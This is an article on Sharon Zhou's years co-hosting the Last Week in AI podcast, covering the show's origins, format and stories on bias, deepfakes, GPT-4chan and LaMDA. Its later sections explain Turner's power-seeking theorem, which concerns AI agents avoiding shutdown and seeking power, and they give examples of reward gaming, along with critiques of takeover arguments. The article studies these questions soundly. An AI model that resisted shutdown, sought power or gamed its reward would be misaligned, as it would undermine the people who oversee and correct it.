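# Sharon Zhou as co-host of the Last Week in AI podcast

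## The podcast, Skynet Today and the two hosts

*Last Week in AI* is a weekly podcast about artificial intelligence news. Andrey Kurenkov and Sharon Zhou, both then PhD students at the Stanford AI Lab, started it in March 2020 under the name Let's Talk AI. Skynet Today, a website Kurenkov had founded two years earlier, published the podcast. Zhou co-hosted for nearly three years, and Jeremie Harris succeeded her in early 2023.

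In Super Data Science's *AGI Could Be Near* (2024), a long interview about his career, Kurenkov estimated that the podcast had only one or two thousand listeners in Zhou's years. Those episodes are interesting mostly because nearly all of them predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, before AI became mainstream news. In them, two working researchers discuss each week's AI stories.

Present harms are the damage done by AI systems already in use, such as biased predictions, false arrests and deepfakes (fabricated pictures, video or audio of real people). Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hype, which Skynet Today set out to counter, means claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. A claim about extinction is hype only if it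 does this, and people who know the field disagree about which claims do. Even so, talk of existential risk is often treated as hype. For example, the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* criticizes "wild claims about possible future existential risk".

### Skynet Today

Kurenkov says the website grew out of his annoyance with some of the news coverage of AI, which he found sensationalist. AI was becoming a mainstream subject in 2017, and OpenAI and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had produced a few splashy stories. He wanted a place to "dehype AI" for general readers, with short articles explaining the technical points the press had missed in a news story.

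The example he gave Super Data Science was Henry Kissinger treating AlphaGo as a sign that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was on its way. He seems to have misremembered the timing, because Kissinger's essay on AI appeared in the *Atlantic* in June 2018, according to Scientific American's *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, and Skynet Today had already launched that April. The Facebook chatbot scare of 2017 does fit the date. Facebook's AI lab had built two chatbots to negotiate with each other, and they developed a shorthand of their own. This was remarkable but not entirely unexpected, as The Next Web's *The future of AI journalism is less hyperbole and smarter readers* (2020) points out, yet much of the press covered it as though Skynet had been born.

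Skynet is the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Kurenkov meant the website's name as a joke, as if it were a newspaper from a world where machines are taking over. He had doubts about the name because readers could easily mistake the site for what it was meant to mock.

Skynet Today opened with a handful of stories. It ran editorials and digests of recent news. Kurenkov was also an editor at *The Gradient*, an online magazine that went public a month later, in May 2018. *The Gradient* was more technical and meant for discussion within the field, while Skynet Today was for everybody else. In its description, still up on Last Week in AI, the site promises "accessible and informed coverage" and a platform for people with expertise.

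The site's "dehyping" was not limited to reassurance. One headline, "Boston Dynamics' robots — impressive, but far from the Terminator", calmed a fear about future machines. Another introduced a closer look at reports that Amazon's face recognition software, which was already on sale, had mistaken members of Congress for criminals.

The site's criticism of the press was more careful than the word "dehype" suggests. In *AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers*, Kurenkov distinguished tabloids and clickbait, whose portrayals of AI were closer to science fiction than to reality, from newspapers and magazines with specialist reporters. He praised two of those reporters, Cade Metz of the *New York Times* and Tom Simonite of *Wired*. But he argued that even good reporters can mislead, usually without meaning to, through a choice of word, picture or analogy. He based his recommendations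 on his own observations and a survey of AI researchers, online and at the Stanford AI Lab, and admitted that researchers do not always follow them. Metz came on the podcast in April 2021 to discuss his book *Genius Makers*.

Running all this turned out to be too much work, so Kurenkov eventually wound down the articles and kept the newsletter and the podcast. By 2024, the old website mainly directed visitors to them.

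### The hosts in 2020

Kurenkov worked on robotics and machine learning in the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab, where his advisers were Silvio Savarese and Jeannette Bohg. His paper *Visuomotor Mechanical Search* (2020), from the podcast's first year, is about getting a robot arm to find a known object in a pile of other things. In earlier work, the robot chose from a fixed set of actions or pulled its arm back after every push. Kurenkov and his colleagues wanted it to learn one continuous movement and react as the pile shifted. Learning that by trial and error from camera images is very slow, so during training the robot could consult "teachers", ready-made control policies with information it would not have after training. The show often covered robotics, including Boston Dynamics' machines, while he was doing this research.

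He also wrote habitually. Before Stanford, he taught himself deep learning partly by writing a 10,000-word history of it for his blog.

Zhou took a less common route into AI, which she describes in *Sharon Zhou* (2021), a short first-person profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). She says her double major in classics and computer science at Harvard was the first of its kind there. She then worked at Google as a product manager, found that people "didn't seem hungry enough", and applied to Stanford's PhD programme. Her adviser was Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning.

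She researched generative models, which produce new images, text or sound resembling the data they learned from. In 2020 she worked mainly on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained with opposite objectives. The generator produces images, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Both networks improve through this competition until the generator's output looks convincing.

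Deepfakes came up constantly on the show, and Zhou had measured how easily people mistake generated images for photographs. She and her colleagues proposed a test for this in *HYPE* (2019), short for Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a survey of such tests, describes two versions. In the first, people see images under a time limit that adapts as they go, and the result is the exposure time at which a model's images appear real, for example 250 milliseconds. In the second, which is cheaper, viewers take as long as they like, and the score is how often they misjudge real and fake images. The survey rates HYPE as more reliable than automatic measures, but hard to scale and useless for monitoring a model during training.

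Zhou also taught a three-course series on GANs, made with Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, which opened on Coursera in the autumn of 2020. The podcast ran an excerpt from the launch panel that October, "courtesy of our regular host Sharon". Nearly 40,000 people had enrolled by the time of the September 2021 interview *Generative Adversarial Networks, Andrew Ng & Academia*. She had deliberately mixed lessons on bias in with the technical material. Outside the courses, she worked with Yoshua Bengio's group, using a GAN to show what a street would look like under a flood, and led an informal team that built a tool for hiding the faces of Black Lives Matter protesters in photographs.

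Zhou described the podcast while promoting the course. She told Coursera, in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) Specialization from DeepLearning.AI*, that she and Kurenkov "demystify new AI work and provide ethical commentary on new AI products". Demystifying AI work is close to Kurenkov's purpose for Skynet Today, while the ethical commentary is an addition, at least in emphasis. She was answering a question about ethics in AI, which may have led her to stress that part, but this is her own account of what the show was for.

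By July 2021, Zhou had her doctorate and Kurenkov was still working on his. Towards Data Science's *2021* (2021), a joint episode with the podcast that Harris then hosted, introduced her as "Stanford PhD and former Googler" and him as "Stanford PhD student". According to a later guest biography on People of AI, she finished her doctorate in three and a half years, joined Stanford's adjunct faculty and co-founded a startup to make large language models easier to program and customise. Kurenkov later said she left the show because of the demands of a startup.

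### The launch and the change of name

The first episode came out on 13 March 2020, two days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Its title was "Hello World, Surveillance, and New Research Practices" (a beginner's first computer program traditionally prints "Hello, world"). The next six episodes, through 18 April, all had COVID-19 in their titles. One covered AI's role in fighting the disease "and in Surveilling Us", another covered robotics during the pandemic, and a third featured Matthew Lungren discussing medical uses. In May, Kurenkov interviewed James Zou and Irena Fisher-Hwang about a new Stanford class on data science and COVID-19.

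The date of the name change is easy to get wrong, because podcast directories now show the current title on all past episodes. Guests also didn't always use the official name at the time. When Daniel Leufer and Alexa Steinbrück appeared in October 2020 to talk about their project on misconceptions, they announced it on AI Myths as the "Skynet Today podcast".

The newsletter was called "Last Week in AI" before the podcast was. Between 12 and 18 November 2020, the links in the podcast's show notes switched from Skynet Today's digests to a separate newsletter site with the new name, according to the listing on Last Week in AI. By March 2021, Kurenkov and Zhou were also using the name to number their news episodes, and the 11 March episode was the "49th Last Week in AI episode". The podcast as a whole was still called Let's Talk AI. Show notes from June 2021 directed listeners to a Let's Talk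 AI address for an interview, and on 21 July Towards Data Science wrote of "our friends at the Let's Talk AI podcast".

The next joint episode, Towards Data Science's *2021* (2022), came out on 5 January 2022. The friends were then at "the Last Week In AI podcast", so the change came between those two dates. It had probably happened by 21 October 2021, when the notes to Last Week in AI's *Waymo's Taxi Struggles, Robot Surveillance in Singapore, AI against Human Trafficking* (2021) described the episode as the "74th Last Week in AI podcast episode". This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the news episodes had already carried the label for months.

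### How an episode worked

Kurenkov's team began sending out the written digest as a newsletter in May 2018, before the podcast started. It came out every two weeks for a time, and the podcast notes regularly referred listeners to it for more stories.

In its first weeks the podcast consisted mainly of the two hosts talking about the news. On 25 May 2020 they added a separate short roundup that only summarised the news. In mid-August the roundup ran six minutes and that week's discussion thirty, according to Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI* (2020), a directory listing of the episodes. A listener that summer could get a separate roundup, discussion and interview in the same week.

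On 26 August 2020 Kurenkov and Zhou put summary and discussion into one episode "for the first time" and asked listeners to fill in a survey about it. They kept the arrangement. The episode of 9 December 2020 is typical:

- 0:00 to 0:40, introduction;
- 0:40 to 4:40, summary of the news;
- 4:40 to the end, discussion.

The whole episode lasted 23 minutes, so the hosts had about 18 for their own comments. They had three subjects that week: Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, and trade unions' efforts to bargain over AI at work. If they divided the time evenly, they spent about six minutes on each.

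Ten of the thirty items that Skynet Today released between 14 August and 10 December 2020 were interviews. Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault discussed how to measure AI for policy purposes. Tom Henighan, from OpenAI's safety team, explained a paper on scaling laws, which describe the regular way models improve with size, data and computing power. Nur Ahmed talked about the growing gap in computing power between large companies and most universities.

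The show notes give few credits. They list both hosts for the early discussions, and Kurenkov alone as interviewer of Zou and Fisher-Hwang and, in June 2020, of Tim Hwang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most of the later interviews have no named interviewer. Kurenkov said in 2024 that he still edited every episode by himself. The show notes are unsigned, and there is no record of who picked the stories or wrote the summaries.

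In the autumn of 2021 the format loosened. The October episodes grouped stories under Applications, Research, Ethics and Fun. A few weeks later, the 77th news episode replaced the old division into summary and discussion with a start time for every story. Its first eight stories took up half an hour and ranged from a funding round for Ng's company Landing AI to software that vets boxing referees. The longest, such as those about a Google dataset for classifying emotions in text and the tactile sensors that Facebook was making for robots, lasted four or five minutes. The story about Australia ordering the face recognition company Clearview AI to destroy its database lasted two minutes.

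## What the episode listings show about news, hype and ethics

For most episodes from Zhou's years, the written record consists of show notes with a title, a date and usually a list of headlines. The notes are good evidence of what the show covered and, from November 2021, of roughly how long it spent on each story, but not of what Kurenkov and Zhou thought. Most of the headlines come from the outlets that ran the stories, so an alarming one doesn't mean that either host was alarmed. After August 2020, the notes to news episodes rarely name the hosts, so a reader can't tell who said what, or even whether both were there that week.

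The start times also contain errors. The outline of episode 100 lists one story at 52:35 and the next at 50:37. The notes for the discussions of June and July 2020 list no stories.

Still, the episode titles make the show's main interests clear. Skynet Today released 37 news episodes between 2 August 2020 and 7 May 2021. Eleven of their titles mention face recognition or the company Clearview AI, and ten mention deepfakes. Because some mention both, 18 of the 37 mention at least one of these subjects. Six mention GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and one more mentions a Chinese equivalent. None mentions human extinction, a subject better suited to the show's year-in-review conversations with Harris.

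### Face recognition and biased systems

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces, built from photographs copied off the web. Skynet Today's news roundup of 31 May 2020 covered an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit against the company. In August the show covered Clearview's contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In January 2021 it covered the jump in police use of the software after the attack on the Capitol, when officers were trying to identify the mob. One episode that February was titled "More Unethical AI Research, More Google Drama, More Clearview AI".

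Later Clearview stories were more mixed. In November 2021 the company finally took part in a federal accuracy test. An October 2022 story was about public defenders getting the tool as well as the police.

Other stories involved the police directly. A roundup in June 2020 included a wrongful arrest that resulted from face recognition and a ban that Democratic lawmakers wanted. That October, Skynet Today listed a report that the Los Angeles police had used the technology 30,000 times in a decade despite past denials. Another story that month was about activists turning face recognition on the police. The longest segment of episode 100, in June 2022, was a little over eight minutes on a face search engine that anyone could use.

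The newsletter sometimes covered the same events as the podcast. In August 2020, it carried a report that New York police had used face recognition to hunt for a Black Lives Matter activist, and that dozens of officers then besieged the activist's home. A podcast episode that month had "NYPD" in its title.

The podcast covered bias from its fourth episode on, when Kurenkov and Zhou (2020) discussed commercial speech software in *Bias in Voice Recognition, Debates in AI, and Robotics*. Going by the listed start times, the show spent about four minutes in November 2021 on a study that found AI diagnosis of skin cancer at risk of being less accurate for dark skin. In December it spent over five minutes on an investigation of crime prediction software that, according to the headline listed by Skynet Today, had disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

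The Skynet Today roundup *Pentagon AI, Deep Learning‘s Limits, Discharging Patients, and Robust AI* (2020) included a July story about AI that helps hospitals decide when to send patients home. Since February 2019, one of Minnesota's largest health systems had used such a tool for tens of thousands of patients without telling them. Staff worried that disclosure would derail conversations and undermine trust. Last Week in AI argued that this worry was all the more reason to evaluate the tool openly and inform the people affected. The newsletter objected to the secrecy and possible bias, but allowed that some uses of AI in care might be productive.

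### Deepfakes, Tesla and autonomous weapons

Most of the deepfake stories were about abuse. In October 2020 the show covered Telegram bots that automatically made abusive images, and in February 2021 it covered deepfake pornography and the laws that might stop it. The July 2020 newsletter covered "Oliver Taylor", supposedly a student at the University of Birmingham, who had attacked an activist couple and seemed not to exist. By September 2022 the subjects included impostors using deepfakes to get hired.

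But the show also picked harmless and even admirable uses, which suggests it wasn't choosing stories only to frighten listeners. In July 2020 Skynet Today described an HBO documentary as using the technology "for good", and in May 2021 another story covered film dubbing that would keep an actor's original performance.

The Tesla stories repeatedly involved a gap between what the company promised and what its cars could do. Autopilot and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving are driver assistance systems, so the driver has to stay ready to take over. In July 2020 the newsletter reported that a Munich court had banned Tesla advertising about autonomous driving as misleading. An episode in May 2021 covered Tesla's private admission that Elon Musk had been exaggerating, a fatal crash in California, and an inquiry into whether the company was breaking state rules. Later episodes covered a withdrawn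 software update, another crash and, in October 2022, a lawsuit over Musk's predictions. These stories are about present harms as well as hype, because a driver who believes the advertising may stop watching the road.

The show covered weapons less often, but did so throughout the period. In February 2021 it covered a US commission that saw a "moral imperative" to explore AI weapons. That December it covered the US government's refusal to support a ban on "killer robots", and then the UN talks that ended without a deal.

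The most interesting weapons story is from June 2021, when the press reported that a drone had hunted down a human target on its own. Skynet Today put "a Killer Drone?!" in the title of that week's episode and "Killer Robots (?)" in the next week's. The second episode also listed an article whose headline was phrased as a question. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that someone on the show doubted the story and thought it worth returning to.

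### Google's ethics researchers

The show had already covered Timnit Gebru before she left Google. In June 2020 she argued about bias with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. The notes to that week's roundup include the comment that a deep learning pioneer "still seems to have something to learn about AI bias", one of the few comments in the notes that openly favor one side.

In December 2020, Gebru said that Google had fired her after rejecting a paper she had co-written, which questioned an AI technology central to its search engine. Google said she had resigned. According to Fortune (2020), the company's chief executive promised an investigation, and a group of its AI researchers demanded that a vice president, Megan Kacholia, be removed from their chain of command. The episode's title, "The firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru", presents her disputed account as fact, whereas the headline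 in the show notes, "Google Researcher Says She Was Fired", attributes the claim to her.

The show kept following the story. In January 2021 it covered Google's instruction to its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, and then its sidelining of a second ethics researcher, Margaret Mitchell. Google dismissed Mitchell in February, and the "Google drama" the show covered that month was a reshuffle of the team's leadership. In April a research manager quit over the two departures. In May the show covered Google's plan to double its ethics research staff.

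The episode of 9 December 2021 covered the opening of Gebru's research centre for nearly four minutes, according to the times in Skynet Today's outline. Last Week in AI's *FDA Clearances, Firing at Google AI, AI for Apple Watch* (2022) covered another dismissal from Google's AI staff for almost six. Eighteen months is a long time for a weekly news show to follow a personnel dispute, but the hosts' interest makes sense because both are researchers in the field and the dispute was partly about whether a company's scientists could publish criticism of its products.

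### How the show handled hype

The episode of 18 April 2020 was about the quality of AI news and about "pseudo AI" companies, which advertise an AI product but use people to do some of the work they are still trying to automate. Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI News #60* covered both subjects that month. It discussed a paper in the journal *AI & Society* whose corresponding author, the philosopher Veljko Dubljević, found sophisticated discussion in AI journalism but plenty of room for improvement. He suggested that reporters consult both technologists and ethicists. According to the newsletter, jabbing at unwarranted predictions is fun, but the field's ethical challenges are real.

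Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI News #63* questioned a report that software had diagnosed COVID-19 from CT scans with 96% accuracy. It called this figure "unbelievably high" for software without external validation, meaning a test on data from outside the original study. Caution proved justified for a related technique. In July 2021, the show covered a finding that models for detecting the disease on chest X-rays were unsuitable for clinical use.

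Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI News #58* argued more boldly that the pandemic had "blown up the myth" that robots would entirely replace human workers, because machines were still far from human intelligence and dexterity. That was fair about the robots of 2020, which were disinfecting hospitals and making deliveries, but it is a weak argument about later ones.

The newsletter put such stories under a regular heading, "Concerns & Hype". In July 2020 it covered biased risk scores for criminal defendants, the "Oliver Taylor" affair, the Tesla ruling and a prediction that AI progress would slow. The shared heading was convenient, but it didn't separate documented problems, such as the biased risk scores, from hype.

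The same issue covered both GPT-3 and the limits of deep learning. It linked to a writer who had tried GPT-3 and was "blown away". In the study that led the issue, researchers from MIT and two other universities compared the computing used by models in 1,058 papers with the growth in hardware. They concluded that, without greater efficiency, the cost of training the best models would become prohibitive. The newsletter wisely presented this as the researchers' claim. Language models went on improving quickly, with both heavier spending and more efficient training.

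The show picked stories that criticized GPT-3 and stories about how convincing its writing could be. In September 2020 it included an attack on "media hype" over an opinion piece that the *Guardian* had generated with GPT-3 and then edited. In October it covered a GPT-3 bot that had posted on Reddit for a week without anyone noticing. One November episode paired LeCun's criticism of the model with a blogger's account of using it to reach the front page of Hacker News five times. Both stories could be true, since a model can fool casual readers and still understand much less than they suppose.

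### GPT-4chan and LaMDA

Two controversies in June 2022 tested the show's approach, and in both cases a written treatment survives.

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made the language model GPT-4chan by further training an existing model, GPT-J, on posts from a 4chan message board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. The model learned to imitate those posts. Kilcher then let bots running it post on the board as if they were people, and they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. He also released the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it over 1,400 times before the site blocked access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", as Fortune (2022) reported. Kilcher replied to critics that nobody had shown him a concrete instance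 of harm.

The first story in episode 101 was Kurenkov's essay on the affair, *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy*, published in The Gradient (2022). He compared Kilcher's defence to releasing a malware toolkit and calling it harmless a few days later. He argued that the release made it easier to get a hate speech bot, and that Kilcher could have made researchers ask for access, as others did with sensitive datasets. Kurenkov granted that the model might help detect hate speech, and he called Kilcher's actions harmful and unethical "to some extent", but not grossly so. His case rests on the risk Kilcher added, though he had no measure of its size.

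Kilcher had also boasted that GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Models that have absorbed those misconceptions do worse than random guessing on its multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4chan did too, though by a smaller margin than GPT-3. Kurenkov countered that the extra training had probably made GPT-4chan forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and he argued that training on random text would raise the score further.

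Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment, and episode 102 included a segment of over five minutes on it. Kurenkov's opinion is well documented, but Zhou's is not, and it would be a mistake to attribute the views in his essay to her.

The other controversy was about LaMDA, a Google chatbot. On 11 June the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation in which LaMDA called itself a person, and he argued that it was sentient. According to Fortune (2022), Google put him on paid leave for leaking confidential information and for other actions, such as trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. Fortune also reported that almost every prominent researcher who commented thought he was wrong. Jacky Liang (2022) wrote in *Last Week in AI #172* that "hype and chaos ensued".

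The Last Week in AI newsletter's explainer *LaMDA’s Sentience is Nonsense* gives two arguments against the claim that LaMDA was sentient. The first is that LaMDA predicts likely continuations of a conversation, and Lemoine had opened by telling it he assumed it wanted people to know it was sentient. A suitable prompt could equally make LaMDA talk as Mount Everest, or make GPT-3 talk as a squirrel. This is a good argument against treating the transcript as evidence of sentience. The second is that LaMDA couldn't be sentient at all because, like a keyboard, it does nothing between inputs and so has no continuous existence. This argument is much weaker, because it assumes that consciousness needs an uninterrupted process, a philosophical claim the explainer doesn't defend.

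Episode 102 spent just under a minute on the explainer, after a longer discussion the week before. In July the show briefly returned to the subject, with a chatbot company's chief executive who said that regular users often come to believe their chatbots are sentient.

### Two episodes by the clock

Episode 101, dated 17 June 2022, shows how much ethics and hype could dominate a week. Its news ran for 38 minutes and 17 seconds, from 1:13 to 39:30. The lengths below are calculated from Skynet Today's published start times.

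| Story | Start | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | 1:13 | 7:01 |
| LaMDA | 8:14 | 6:06 |
| US investigation of Tesla Autopilot's safety | 14:20 | 3:45 |
| Axon's taser drone | 28:52 | 3:50 |
| Six other stories | | 17:35 |

Axon, which makes police equipment, had paused a plan for drones armed with tasers after members of its ethics board resigned. The four named stories took 20 minutes and 42 seconds, or 54% of the time spent on news. That share depends on which stories one includes, and adding a funding round for a maker of autonomous military aircraft would raise it to 62%.

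But June 2022 was an unusual month. In the 15 December 2021 episode, the crime prediction investigation and two Tesla stories took up about a third of the running time.

Episode 108, of 10 September 2022, had 53 minutes of news, mostly about applications: finding the origin of hard-to-diagnose cancers, decoding speech from brain activity, monitoring forests in Maine, and taking drive-through orders. The longest story, at six minutes, was about North American companies buying robots. The episode also spent about three minutes on a review that found little robust evidence of AI's effect on clinical outcomes. New York's law on bias in hiring software got 37 seconds, and Clearview's face recognition glasses for the Air Force got one minute.

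## What Zhou said about harms and existential risk

In her surviving statements from 2020 to 2022, Zhou talks mostly about present harms: surveillance, biased data, and a field that drives away people who care about its effects. She doesn't estimate the risk of extinction or say whether people should worry about it. She may well have said more in three long recorded conversations from 2021 and early 2022, which have short notes but no readily available transcripts.

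### Bias and surveillance

Zhou's earliest statements on this subject date from around the launch of her GAN courses in autumn 2020. When Coursera asked her about ethics in AI, she said that without it some people might never enter the field and others might be pushed out. Her answer was about who gets to build AI rather than the people it affects, who are the more usual subject of AI ethics. She called Timnit Gebru's work "foundational" to understanding why ethics should be part of building AI.

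She also said that evaluating a model includes deciding what "good" means. A model could do well on her HYPE test, for example, while producing faces of only one ethnic group.

In her Stanford HAI profile of 4 January 2021, Zhou said the protest photograph tool was meant to keep protesters from being "pursued for arrest". She wanted to show that people can work in AI without working on surveillance or on something "dystopian down the road", and she thought they could even use the same technology to counter such uses. The phrase "dystopian down the road" is the closest she came in the profile to a forecast, and it concerns what people choose to build, not machines escaping their control. She worried that "people who care are leaving the field".

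Zhou also saw generative models as a partial remedy for bias. Medical datasets contain few patients with rare cancers and too few from ethnic minorities, and a generative model can create extra examples for a diagnostic system to learn from. This can help, but the generator learns from the same limited data, so it can produce variations of cases it has seen much more easily than it can supply the missing ones.

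The first joint review with Harris, in July 2021, ran for 43 minutes. *Reflecting on AI news in 2021 (so far)* (2021) lists three stories, all of which the show had covered earlier that year, according to Skynet Today:

- an OpenAI system that drew pictures from captions, such as an armchair shaped like an avocado (14 January);
- a false arrest in New Jersey after a facial recognition match (7 January);
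- a "new" Nirvana song, made with AI software 27 years after Kurt Cobain's death (16 April).

The avocado armchair was an example of image generation, Zhou's specialty, and the arrest was the kind of present harm she had discussed in January. Existential risk isn't on the list, although the three hosts also discussed "general trends", which could have included it. The introduction on Towards Data Science describes AI progress as "accelerating exponentially", but that wording comes from Harris's podcast.

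Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer also interviewed Zhou and Kurenkov on the AI Today Podcast, when Last Week in AI was still called Let's Talk AI. The notes to the episode, *Interview with Andrey Kurenkov and Sharon Zhou from Let's Talk AI Podcast*, mention only that they discussed the biggest trends in AI.

### The January 2022 review

The second joint review was Last Week in AI's *Looking Back at AI in 2021 with Jeremie from Towards Data Science* (2022). Its chapter list starts with multimodal models, which combine text with images or other data, and goes on to hardware and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The episode covered a paper on power-seeking from 26:15 to 32:30 and "Safety and assumptions" from 32:30 to 35:20. Together these took nine minutes, or 18% of the episode. The episode spent three minutes near the end on Gebru's new research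 institute.

According to the notes, the paper makes a "compelling case" for prioritizing alignment. Although the notes appear on Kurenkov and Zhou's site, the text probably came from Harris's side, because a few lines earlier the writer says "we" spoke with an OpenAI researcher on an episode of the Towards Data Science podcast. Zhou's name doesn't appear in the notes or in the version on Towards Data Science.

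Harris's view is much better documented. Later that month he released an interview with Alex Turner, the paper's lead author. In the notes to Towards Data Science's *Alex Turner* (2022), Harris described a long debate between people who worry that powerful AI could displace or even eliminate humanity and people who dismiss this as Hollywood nonsense that treats machines as human. He thought the paper had strengthened the first group's argument. He now expected highly capable systems "by default" to do things such as prevent people from shutting them down and, in the limit, cause catastrophes that put humanity at risk.

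### The power-seeking theorem

The paper builds on an older idea called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022). Critics replied that this reads human motives into machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to show mathematically that the tendency can come from the structure of a decision problem, without human-like drives.

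They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discount rate, written γ, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible.

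Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is switched off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction with three doors, each opening into a room it will never leave. Left therefore leads to one end state and right to three. Being off has its own reward, like any other state. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so no state has an advantage and ties have probability zero.

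If the robot maximizes its average reward over the long run, only the end state matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

The result depends on γ, the weight the robot gives to future rewards. At γ = 0 only the next state matters, so the robot compares the off state with the junction, and each is better half the time. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4, which rises from one half to three quarters as γ increases from 0 to 1.

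Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step. With uniform rewards, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. An action counts as power-seeking when it leads to states with more power, so the robot seeks power in this sense by going right, even though it has only kept three options open.

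The general argument relies on symmetry; independent draws only simplify the arithmetic. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The highest reward lands on the right in 18 of them and on the left in six, whatever the rewards are. More generally, if one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers and something more, it is optimal for more reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that such symmetries occur in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed.

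But "most reward functions" is a count of possible reward functions, and engineers don't pick rewards at random. If the agent is rewarded only for being off, its best policy is to go left. The off state even has the most power under that reward function, because power depends on which goals one averages over.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem is about optimal policies in a fully specified model. Training improves a system's behaviour step by step, and may leave it well short of optimal. The trained system also does not necessarily adopt the training reward as its own goal. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal to learned policies to future work, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. The January 2022 notes go much further, presenting dangerous behaviour by capable AI as something to expect by default.

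A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses that gap by extending the theory to learned policies. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, other extensions cover a class of sub-optimal policies and agents that learn their own goals. These results answer the objection that no real system is optimal, but they don't establish how much power a system would seek, or at whose expense.

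Thorstad's strongest objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is that even if power is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, or pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires that they go that far. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

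Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he argues that these systems were very simple, and that modern language models understand much better what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused.

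That refusal is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from an agent's behaviour in a long task. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower people would have no reason to tell them. His demand for a stronger argument is still fair, since the theorem alone falls far short of showing that catastrophe would follow.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He finds that power is a convergent goal on several formal definitions, but proves that the options an agent might face can't all be ranked by power or by any other convergent goal. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to how a weak system will behave, but a better guide to the behavior of the very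 powerful systems that worried Harris.

### Present harms and existential risk

In these statements, Zhou never argued that present harms should come before existential risk. Readers can only infer a case for putting them first from her reasons for doing her work. Police could use a photograph to find a protester that same week, and minority patients were already missing from medical data. In both cases, the people at risk were known and a small team could build something to help, as hers had done without institutional support.

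In his January 2022 notes, Harris explicitly makes the case for working on existential risk now. AI was improving quickly, and if capable systems are dangerous by default, making them safe will take deliberate effort. Much depends on that premise, which the theorem only partly supports. But a reader could doubt it and still want the research done, because a solution might take years and would be of little use after a catastrophe. The strength of this case depends on how likely the danger is and how much researchers can do about it before the systems exist. Harris is more persuasive about the stakes than about either of these.

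Zhou's work in 2022 related to both harms and existential risk. Her profile on the Innovators Under 35 list (2022) describes her efforts to build benchmarks for generative models, which she considered among the most capable and least understood AI systems. She wanted to know how fast they were progressing and asked, "is it safe, and to what extent can it be deployed?" The profile's examples of harm are deepfakes, fake news articles and toxic chatbots, but her question applies equally to more dangerous systems.

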